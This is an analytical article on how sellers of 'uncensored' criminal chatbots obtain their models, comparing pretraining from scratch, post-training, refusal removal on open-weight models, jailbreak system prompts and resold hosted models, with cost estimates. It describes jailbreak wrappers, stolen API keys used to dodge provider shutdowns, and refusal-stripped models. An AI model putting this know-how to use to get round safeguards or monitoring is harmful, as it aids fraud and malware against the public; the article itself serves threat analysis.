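# Uncensored malicious language models: trained from scratch or built on existing models?

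## What "uncensored" means and how such a model can be made

An uncensored model is a language model that seldom refuses a request, even one for a scam letter or a piece of malware. Sellers on criminal forums, messaging apps and ordinary websites offer chatbots of this kind by subscription, and some of them say they made the model themselves. The developer of Xanthorox claims to run "custom-built" models on dedicated servers, as Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo report in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. The operators of Kriminal call their service "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" in an advertisement that ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reproduces. (A jailbreak is wording meant to make a model answer what its makers trained it to refuse. An API is the interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's.)

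Xanthorox's claim is about who made the model, while Kriminal's slogan rules out only one of at least five ways to get an uncensored model. Telling these ways apart requires some knowledge of how chatbots are made.

### From raw text to a chatbot

A scammer might ask a language model to write an email that poses as the recipient's bank and asks for a password. The model's response depends on how far its training has progressed.

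A language model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The US public radio station WYSU (2026) compares them to knobs and dials on a machine. The weights start out random, so at first the scammer's request produces gibberish. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, adjusts them over an enormous collection of text until the model predicts well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data as well as its weights. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, went through about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic papers and code in its initial pretraining. Web text on that scale is bound to include scam emails, many of them in warnings about scams, so a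 model can learn what such an email looks like without anyone intending it.

This stage produces a base model, which is awkward to use because it only continues text. Given the scammer's line, it may produce a passable email, or it may produce three more requests in the same style, or the rest of a forum thread in which somebody asked for such an email.

Post-training fixes this. Developers train the base model on example requests with good answers, then usually on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. The trained model writes the scammer's email, unless the developers also included examples of declining requests like this, in which case it refuses.

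How much does post-training really add? The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training merely brings it to the surface. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made that measurable. They define the complexity of a task T, for somebody who already holds the weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses those weights to reach a score of δ:

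C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Any extra training data or extra weights count toward the program's length. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers built programs and used their lengths as upper bounds. On mathematics, translation and instruction following, pretraining first made strong scores possible, but often only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs achieved strong scores, and for some tasks 151 kilobytes were enough. The same paper cites a 2023 result by Zhou and colleagues that 1,000 examples can turn a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower. None of these tasks is criminal, so applying the result to malware or fraud is an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one. Good pretrained weights are the expensive part of a chatbot, and anyone who gets them for free has most of what a chatbot needs.

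Two more layers of protection stand between a finished model and the scammer. The operator of a chatbot normally adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before every conversation to set the chatbot's name, manner and limits. Many models are also hosted, meaning that they run on the provider's computers and customers reach them over the internet. The provider can then filter and log the scammer's requests and close the account. Cisco Talos, a security research group, calls the trained protections "alignment" and the real-time filters "guardrails". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining such layers so that one failure does less damage. An open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, run and alter, comes with only its trained refusals, without the provider's filters and logs.

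### Where refusals come from

The standard way to teach a model to refuse is to post-train it on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains why the model also learns to refuse harmful requests that weren't in the training set. The model represents harmful requests similarly, so training on one changes its answers to the others. The training also made the model refuse some normal requests, with the probability of refusal reaching about 10% in the early and middle phases.

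A model trained from scratch, meaning pretrained by the seller from random starting weights, therefore has no trained refusals unless somebody adds them. The sellers are right about that, but such a model may still refuse requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models with no chat training refused 48% of harmful requests, against 90% for the chat versions. (Both kinds refused 3% of harmless requests.) A plausible source is web text, which has come to include many chatbot answers, including refusals, since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, fellows in a program run by the AI company Anthropic trained base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics transcripts. The models then followed instructions on other subjects too, and some of them often refused harmful requests, although nobody had trained them to do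 so.

Developers can also deliberately teach a model to refuse during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why, then adding them to the pretraining text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) uses a related method that adds reflections on safety to pretraining. Before any post-training, two versions of this method reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 9.9% for a base model to 2.9% and 1.0%. So a seller who pretrains on recent web text can't assume the model will never refuse, and may have to train it to comply, as others do.

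Leaving out safety training also saves little. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs (the processors used for AI training), which would cost a few million dollars to rent. Roughly 47 of those days went into the base model and nine into post-training. A developer who skipped post-training would save about a sixth of the time but would have only the base model described above, which continues text and is awkward to use. Refusal examples account for only part of those nine days. The longest stage was about five days of reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. Commercial labs spend more than this on safety, for instance on testing and monitoring, but a seller who downloads somebody else's model avoids that expense too.

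### Five routes to an uncensored service

A seller who wants a chatbot that writes the bank email has these options:

| Route | Who made the weights | Who runs the computers | Who can cut the seller off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one's own model | The seller | The seller, or a company that rents out machines | The company renting out the machines |
| Post-training somebody else's base model | The base model's developer, with changes by the seller | The seller, or a company that rents out machines | The company renting out the machines |
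| Refusal removal on an open-weight model | The model's developer, with changes by the seller or a third party | The seller, or a company that rents out machines | The company renting out the machines |
| Running an unaltered open-weight model under a system prompt | The model's developer | The seller, or a company that serves open-weight models to customers | Whichever company runs or rents out the machines |
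| Reselling a hosted model | The provider | The provider | The provider, and any middleman that forwards the requests |

Web hosts and payment processors can drop a seller on any of these routes, but that takes away the shop and leaves the model.

Only a seller who pretrains a model can truthfully say it was made "from scratch". Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, makes even that claim a little less clear. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes it as a way to develop a model faster and at much lower cost. If the new model started from random weights, the seller did make its weights, but much of what they encode came from someone else's model. Distillers presumably start more often from a downloaded model, in which case the work belongs in the table's second or third row.

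Honest and dishonest sellers are hardest to tell apart when they post-train somebody else's base model. A thousand good examples with no refusals among them may well be enough to produce a competent chatbot that complies with most requests. The seller did train something, so calling the result "our own model" is about half true. Continued pretraining, in which the seller feeds an existing model more text from one field, such as malware reports, makes the claim sound more convincing, but someone else still paid for most of the training.

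Refusal removal means any change to the weights meant to stop a model refusing. WYSU reports that it used to take time and expertise but has recently become far more accessible. Sellers don't need to do it themselves, because other people publish the altered models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied such models as back ends for criminal services and traced them through the ways one open model is derived from another, such as further training, merging and compression. The altered models are often worse products than the originals. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* tested several models altered or trained to comply with everything. Many of them endorsed users' delusions, and some gave a harmful answer and then expressed regret for it when questioned. Such a model still attracts criminal buyers because, as ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age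 of AI* (2026) points out, no provider can monitor or restrict it when it runs on the buyer's own machine.

Some sellers can skip altering the model. Open-weight models differ a great deal in how readily they refuse requests as released, and a system prompt can make a permissive one refuse even less. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), an unaltered instruction-following model from the French company Mistral complied with about 70% of requests in a test set of clearly harmful ones. That model is an outlier. The unmodified models tested for *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe requests. The test sets differ, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to show that the choice of model matters.

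Reselling takes the least work. The seller opens an account with a provider, writes a system prompt containing a jailbreak, and forwards customers' requests to the provider's model under a new product name. Such a service is usually called a wrapper. The provider can see the traffic and disable the seller's account. Google did this after tracing Xanthorox to commercial models, including its own Gemini, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Sellers can reduce this risk by using stolen API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a hosted model. If the provider shuts down a stolen key, the victim's account is cut off and the seller switches to another key.

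People accept that risk, even though free weights are available, mostly because they want a better model. Sancho and colleagues argue that models run locally still can't match what the big providers offer. The *International AI Safety Report* put the lag of open-weight models at less than a year in November 2025, and a year is a long time in this field. The same report found that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, which is good enough for someone who only occasionally needs to find a working system prompt.

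### The missing options in "from scratch or modified"

A seller can offer such a service without changing any model weights, either by running an unaltered model under a system prompt or by reselling access to a hosted model. People usually ask only whether the model was trained from scratch or modified from an open-weight model, which leaves out both options. Showing that a service doesn't run on any known altered model therefore doesn't establish that the seller trained one, since the service could be using an unaltered or resold model.

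Security firms also place much of the trade in the omitted options. ThreatDown sorts most of what sellers market as criminal AI into jailbreak wrappers, resellers that mark up access to a legitimate model, and "vaporware", where the seller takes the money and delivers nothing. It calls models built from scratch on malicious data "vanishingly rare". Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a market consolidating around jailbroken access sold as a service. Rapid7 (2026) lists wrappers, open-weight deployments and stolen AI accounts together. One service may also use several routes at once. Kriminal's code, for example, refers to both a hosted model and an open-weight one that a middleman serves.

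### Why missing refusals say little about origin

The absence of refusals doesn't prove that sellers built something new, though they offer it as proof. A scammer can get the email by any route in the table. The Mistral model complied with most harmful requests as its maker released it. Large labs also produce uncensored versions of their own flagship models for research, since a model that refuses is hard to test for dangerous abilities. The fellows' experiments included three such versions of Anthropic's Claude, and one of them complied with almost every harmful request.

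Refusals are no better as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Another of those Claude versions still refused fairly often, and base models refuse even without safety training.

A system prompt is somewhat stronger evidence. Someone who had pretrained a model without refusals would seem to have little reason to open every conversation by telling it to disregard its rules. Sancho and colleagues found such instructions in Xanthorox and asked why a self-hosted model would need them. This counts against the seller, but it isn't proof, because a base model trained on recent web text may refuse without having been trained to, and its owner might well use the same kind of prompt to stop it.

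## Calculating the cost of training from scratch

Anyone can check a seller's claim to have pretrained a model by estimating what the training would have cost. The computing cost depends mostly on the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on, and the arithmetic can be done by hand.

### The standard estimate

Engineers estimate the work in a pretraining run with one short formula:

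C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations (additions and multiplications), N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies a number by the weight and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards from the error in the prediction, which takes about four more. Two of these pass the error back to earlier parts of the network, and two work out how the weight should change. The formula ignores the operations that compare tokens with one another, which add little to the total unless the texts are very long.

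Getting from operations to money takes two more steps:

GPU-hours = C ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

Cost = GPU-hours × rental price per hour

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same conversion. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU that came out in 2022. Its peak is 989 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training, but no training run sustains that, because the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run achieves. At 40%, which is a good result, one H100 does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At a round price of $2 an hour, three models of different sizes come out like this:

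| Model | Training text | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion parameters | 400 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10²² | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 505,000 | $1.0 million |
| Mixture of experts, 37 billion active parameters | 15 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $4.7 million |

Each row resembles a real model. GPT-J, released by the research group EleutherAI in 2021, has 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 400 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 (2024) was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, as was DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024.

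A small seller could therefore afford to train a language model. Following the GPT-J recipe would cost $20,000, which is within reach of a moderately successful criminal, and eight GPUs in a single server would finish the run in about 53 days. But the resulting model would be only about as good as the free ones of 2021, before ChatGPT. The same server would need more than seven years to train the 8-billion-parameter model, while a cluster of 1,024 H100s would need about three weeks. A criminal might hope to use stolen cloud accounts for this, but a thousand linked GPUs running at full capacity for three weeks are hard to overlook.

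The last row uses 37 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3, although the model has 671 billion in all. An ordinary model uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 divides most of its weights into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The formula counts only the weights used for a given token, called the active parameters, because the idle ones do no arithmetic. Using all 671 billion would give a cost of about $85 million, 18 times too high. The idle weights still take up memory, so anyone running the model for customers would need at least nine H100s just to hold the full set at one byte per weight.

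The formula gets the order of magnitude right but tends to give figures that are too low. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3, which is close to the 3.3 × 10²⁴ in the table. Olmo 3 is a harder test because its developers published their schedule. For 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, the formula predicts about 740,000 GPU-hours, but the published 47 days on 1,024 GPUs come to almost 1.2 million. Some of that difference is extra training after the initial pretraining, and some is presumably utilization below 40%.

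### GPU prices in late 2026

Two dollars an hour is too low for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two measures from mid-October. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. The measures use different data and cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable, but they give a fair idea of what a buyer would pay. The three runs in the table would cost about $28,000, $1.4 million and $6.4 million at $2.74 an hour, or about $36,000, $1.8 million and $8.3 million at $3.53.

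Utilization can affect the cost of training more than the rental price does. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining at two Chinese companies that they took to be using the H800. This variant of the H100 has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. A seller training a first model on whatever cluster was available might well be at the lower end of that range. At 15% utilization and the advertised price, the 8-billion-parameter model costs $4.8 million to train.

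Frontier runs, which produce the most capable models, cost far more. Epoch AI listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest training run with a known size as of July 2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or some 700 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model. At 40% utilization and $2 an hour, that comes to about $700 million. Large developers pay less because they mostly own their chips or negotiate private contracts. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that estimates based on public rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those based on the cost of hardware and energy. Halving the $700 million gives $350 million, which agrees with Epoch AI's cost estimates, charted up to July 2026 in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The most expensive run cost under a million dollars a decade ago and now costs hundreds of millions, roughly ten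 times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

Developers publish less about their newest models, so the true record is probably higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of frontier training is growing 3.5-fold a year. Total spending far exceeds the cost of any single run. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though much of that presumably went on serving customers.

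### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers the cost of one training run that works the first time. Developers spend most of their research computing on other things, such as small experiments to choose a training recipe, failed runs, synthetic training text, and unreleased models. Denain and Wu could measure the share spent on final training runs at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both disclosed their computing costs when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion.

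If the same shares held for a criminal seller, the $1.4 million run would become a project of $6 million to $14 million. That range is probably too high, because the totals cover whole companies with several products, including a video generator at MiniMax, and a seller can copy a published recipe instead of searching for one. Denain and Wu expected followers to save money this way. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and with three companies and wide error bars, they drew no firm conclusion. Even with a good recipe, runs can crash and code can have bugs, so somebody who has never trained a model at this scale should expect to pay for more than one attempt.

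Training text is nearly free for a small developer. The Allen Institute gives away the cleaned text it used to train Olmo 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars, but much of that money goes on expert-written examples and practice environments for post-training. A developer building a model to write scam letters could mostly do without these.

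The amounts of training text also cast doubt on the common sales pitch that a model learned from criminal material. The smallest amount in the table, 400 billion tokens, equals about three million books, and no collection of malware and fraud manuals comes near that size. A criminal model trained from scratch would therefore have to learn English, and most of its programming, from the same ordinary web pages as other models.

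Salaries add substantially to the cost. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Five people at DeepSeek's rates would cost $500,000 to $1 million a year, about the price of the 8-billion-parameter run at $2 an hour. A lone developer working for a share of the profits would not need a salary, but anyone able to do the work has well-paid legal alternatives.

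Post-training follows pretraining and was a small part of the work on Olmo 3. Some companies now put much more into it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI decided to concentrate on post-training a smaller model. Reinforcement learning also uses hardware inefficiently, because the model has to write long answers before they can be scored. Denain and Wu assume utilization of only 5–20% for this stage, so each operation costs more than in pretraining.

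Distillation is a cheap way to avoid much of this cost. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's answers are enough to pass on a good part of its reasoning ability. For a student model with 32 billion parameters, the formula gives about 540 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,500 at the October price. Even if the true cost were several times that, it would be trivial compared with pretraining. But the student must already be a competent model, and pretraining one of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 3,750 times as much computing. A seller who downloads the student's pretrained weights doesn't pay for that computing.

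The last omission is the cost of serving users, which doesn't depend on who trained the model. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculated in September 2026 that open-weight models on rented hardware cost $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens of output. A million tokens is enough for a couple of thousand scam emails. Those prices assume the machines are always busy, but a small criminal service will have idle hours. One H100 at $2.74 an hour costs almost $2,000 a month even if nobody uses it. The seller of a wrapper pays only for the requests customers send, which is another reason for a seller with few customers to resell somebody else's model.

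### How fast the cost falls

Training a model to a fixed level of ability, rather than to match the best available, gets cheaper every year, partly because hardware improves. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so a million dollars' worth of computing costs about $670,000 a year later. Renters don't always benefit. In October 2026, the rental index for the four-year-old H100 was 4.6% higher than a month before.

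Better training methods account for more, though nobody knows exactly how much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates. Epoch AI found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated about 3 from the prices of running models. This is weaker evidence about training, since a model can become cheaper to run without having been cheaper to train.

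Newer estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. It looks only at models from 2023 to 2025 and fits a line through those that reached each level with the least computing so far. Anson Ho, who reviewed this literature for Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Published estimates range from 1.1 to 300. Ho attributes this spread to small datasets, hidden training budgets and developers who tune their models to the benchmarks, and concedes that one critic's objection could mean the rate in one of Ho's own papers is up to nine times too high.

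DeepSeek-V3 is about two years old, so a seller who wanted to match it in late 2026 wouldn't have to repeat the original $6.4 million run. At a 2-fold improvement a year, the same ability should now cost about $1.6 million. At 3-fold it should cost $700,000, and at 10-fold $64,000. Ho's upper bound of 50-fold would make it less than $3,000, which is hard to believe and a good reason not to rely on that end of the range.

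Much of the progress in reducing training costs seems to come from better data, including text written by other models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A seller who saves money by training on another model's output has a weaker claim to have trained a model from scratch.

The other complication is that some methods help large runs more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main inventions of 2012–2023 one at a time. An earlier paper had credited that period with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but at small scale Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold. Further experiments showed that much of the missing gain appears only as the amount of computing grows. The small-scale experiments used at most 10¹⁸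 operations, and even the $20,000 model in the table takes more than ten thousand times that. If the trend extrapolates across several orders of magnitude, a seller's run would be large enough to get most of the benefit.

### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap with free models

A seller can therefore expect to afford, within a few years, a model that only a well-funded company can train today. But by then the company will have used the same chips and many of the same methods to train a better one.

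Suppose the seller has a budget B and a developer of free models has a larger budget L, and the cost of any fixed level of ability falls by a factor g each year for both. The seller can then match the model that the developer made this many years ago:

lag = ln(L ÷ B) ÷ ln(g)

If hardware improves 1.49-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, g is about 4.5, and a seller with $100,000 is 2.8 years behind a developer who spends $6.4 million on a run. The lag shrinks to a year and a half if methods improve 10-fold a year, and grows to nearly four years if they improve only 2-fold. Waiting doesn't shorten the lag, because the formula doesn't depend on the date. In five years the seller will have a far better model but will be just as far behind, or further behind if the developer's budget has grown.

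This assumes that both sides benefit equally from new methods. Epoch AI looked for ways the side with less computing might benefit more. That side is unlikely to gain an edge by inventing better methods, because testing ideas takes a lot of computing and the rich laboratories pay the most for talent. Copying published ideas helps everyone, and the copier still needs months to train a model. Distillation could help the weaker side more, because it lets a developer train a model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this reduces the computing needed several-fold. A 5-fold reduction would cut the seller's lag from 2.8 years to 1.7. But the makers of free models can distill too. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all of which release open-weight models, of distilling Claude, so distillation may give the seller little advantage over them.

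Criminals don't need the best model, which gives the seller a better argument. Writing a convincing scam email takes a fixed level of ability, and once a model with that ability is cheap enough to train, the lag no longer matters for that purpose. Savings are also larger for narrow skills. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science questions and several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. This is a good argument that training from scratch is possible, and it gets stronger every year. It isn't a good reason to do it, because free models reached the same level of ability earlier, and even a seller who closed the gap completely would have paid for a model no better than a free one.

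The free models are good enough for paying businesses. In July 2026, open-weight models from five Chinese companies held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter isn't representative, since most users of the big American models reach them in other ways, but its customers can choose among hundreds of models. A seller also doesn't need a data center to run a free model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. Sellers who instead resell a hosted model benefit from falling prices. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops 5- to 10-fold a year.

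This all depends on companies continuing to give good models away. Epoch AI found a roughly constant lag between open models and the frontier, but couldn't say whether it would last, because companies keep changing their release policies. Meta argued for open release in 2024 but has since moved toward closed models, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same, while Baidu moved toward open release after DeepSeek's success. If companies stopped releasing new free models, the existing ones would stay available but no longer improve, and the falling cost of training would begin to close the gap between training from scratch and building on an existing model.

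## Reported training runs by smaller developers

The formula gives about 2.3 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800 hours in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), or $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated 2.5 million hours but only $2.9 million, because it assumed a lower hourly price. Such calculations seem to predict GPU-hours more accurately than dollar costs.

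DeepSeek had an experienced team and its own cluster, though. A criminal seller would be more like a startup or a university lab, and several of those have published what their training runs required.

### Hours and costs

Arcee AI, an American startup that used to adapt other companies' models, released its own model, Trinity Large, in 2026. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the training, and Interconnects' *arcee ai goes all in on open models* quotes the company on the cost. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model from the Italian IT company Engineering Group. *Apertus* (2025) covers a model that Swiss universities trained on a national supercomputer. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe training a small model on consumer graphics cards at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The cheapest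 of these models to train is nanochat, a tiny chatbot whose code Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released for free. Willison (2026) quotes him on the cost.

| Model | Parameters and training text | GPU-hours | Stated cost | What the cost leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion (37 billion active), 14.8 trillion tokens | 2.79 million (H800) | $5.6 million | Earlier research and test runs, salaries |
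| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion, 15 trillion tokens | At least 6 million (GH200) | About 5 GWh of electricity, with no price | Getting the supercomputer ready, salaries |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion, 5.5 trillion tokens in the main stage | 1.38 million (H100) | $2.75 million | Developing the recipe on smaller models, salaries |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 400 billion (13 billion active), 17 trillion tokens | About 1.6 million (B300) | $20 million | Very little: it includes salaries, data and smaller models |
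| EngGPT2 (2026) | 16 billion (3 billion active), 2.5 trillion tokens | 250,000 (A100) | €500,000 | Everything except GPU time |
| Puro-2B (2026) | 2 billion, 1.4 trillion tokens | 22,500 (RTX 5090) | $6,900 | Data preparation, failed and test runs, post-training, salaries |
| nanochat (2026) | About the ability of GPT-2 | 24 (H100) | $73 | Volunteers' work on the recipe |

The hours for Olmo 3, Trinity Large and nanochat are the length of the run multiplied by the number of chips. The developers of the first six models released the weights, so a seller can get any of them for free.

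At 40% utilization, the formula underestimates the hours for each of the five largest runs, by about a fifth for DeepSeek-V3. Ettinger and colleagues' figures for Olmo 3 show how a run loses time. While the training code was running, each GPU processed 1,960 tokens a second, which is 41% utilization. At that speed the main stage should have taken 780,000 GPU-hours, but it took about 980,000. Crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble accounted for the difference, about a fifth of the total.

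Less experienced teams used less of their chips' capacity. EngGPT2 averaged 21% utilization in pretraining and 8% in a later stage. The Apertus developers estimated about 90 days of training on 4,096 GPUs once everything was working. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, twice the formula's figure. According to The Decoder, Trinity Large trained for 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's newest chips. Dividing the formula's operation count by those chip-hours gives a speed of only about a tenth of the chips' rated peak.

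Trinity Large also failed several times before it worked. In the first runs, the routing component sent tokens to the experts more and more unevenly until some experts collapsed and the model stopped improving. Lowering the learning rate and two other adjustments each helped for a while before the problem returned. The team was short of time, so it made six changes at once and never found out which of them solved the problem.

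Arcee's $20 million, roughly half of the venture capital it had raised, covered computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. Trinity Large would cost about $1.9 million by the formula, assuming H100s at $2 an hour, which is less than a tenth of Arcee's total. The other three models account for some of the difference. Even so, Arcee's bill is probably a better guide than DeepSeek's to what a newcomer would spend on a competitive model, because it includes expenses that a newcomer would also have to pay.

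*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a version that the Swiss team made by continued pretraining of its existing models. The logged runs took about 2 million GPU-hours, out of 9 million allocated to the whole project. The log is incomplete, so this share is rough, but it is close to the one Denain and Wu found at MiniMax.

Puro-2B is the exception because it used fewer hours than the formula predicts for its chips. Luo and colleagues reached 73% utilization by their own measure and priced each card at $0.31 an hour by spreading their hardware and electricity costs over five years. An eight-card server costs them about $1,763 a month, so the twelve servers in the second phase would cost almost $1.3 million over the five years. An investment firm provided some of the computing. An RTX 5090 is hard to rent at $0.31 an hour because Nvidia's license terms keep the card off most public rental platforms.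 A seller could still train a model this way, perhaps through one of the private companies that charge similar rates, but $6,900 covers only a few weeks on a cluster that somebody else has already paid for and tuned.

### What the cheapest models can do

Karpathy's $73 pays for three hours on a server with eight H100s. The resulting model scores slightly higher than GPT-2 on an average of 22 tests. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019 and was impressive then, but it would frustrate anyone who has used a chatbot since. In *nanochat*, Willison described a conversation with a $100 version as "almost coherent", and the documentation for nanochat compares the model to a kindergartener. The model could not write the bank email well enough to fool anyone.

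Other hobby-scale projects have similar results. The developer of a Turkish model with 151 million parameters spent $286 on the whole project, according to *ufakzeka-1* (2026), and had an AI assistant write and run the code. Pretraining now needs much less expertise than it did, at least for a small model. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model trained from scratch and another adapted from one of Google's free Gemma models. The base model trained from scratch scored near chance on tests of knowledge, and the Gemma version gave good answers to more everyday questions than the developers' own model did. The developers consider Google's larger pretraining run a possible cause, but the comparison can't prove this because the two models differ in several ways.

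Puro-2B is the cheapest model in the table that a seller might actually use. Luo and colleagues tested it in the same way as two free base models of about the same size and date, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Puro-2B | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 59.7 | 69.8 | 30.7 |
| Short Python programs (HumanEval) | 31.1 | 32.3 | 24.4 |
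| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4 | 64.0 | 59.7 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 25.8 | 37.3 | 25.6 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 42.1 | 60.4 | 39.7 |

Puro-2B's results are surprisingly good for $6,900. It scores below the Qwen model on all five tests but above the Gemma model on four. However, the researchers say that some of the later training text may have contained benchmark questions, and an older free model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 51.2 on the Python test. Still, a small team can now pretrain a model comparable to free models of its size.

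With 2 billion parameters, the model is of a size meant for phones and laptops, and sellers can download much larger ones. In the comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, from 2025, scored 88.8 on exam questions and 91.2 on a stricter version of the Python test. These scores aren't directly comparable with those above, because Qwen had been through post-training and the test setup differed, but the setup alone doesn't explain such a large gap. The smaller model might manage a short scam email, but it would be a poor tool for writing malware, since it gets two out of three short Python exercises wrong.

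More money doesn't guarantee a better model, either. Apertus 70B took more GPU-hours than any other model in the table, but its chat version scored 42.9 on that stricter Python test, while Google's free Gemma 3 27B scored 79.2. The Swiss team had other aims, such as covering many languages and using only text it was entitled to use. Olmo 3 took less computing, and its improved version, Olmo 3.1, scored 91.5, about the same as Qwen 3 32B. So a skilled team with a few million dollars can match a good free model of the same size.

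### What builders of security models chose

Companies that want a model with specialist knowledge of cybercrime face almost the same choice as the sellers, and they mostly build on an existing model. In 2025, Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B, a model for security analysts. Its developers continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 5 billion tokens of security text. According to Cisco, the resulting model matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama on some security tests.

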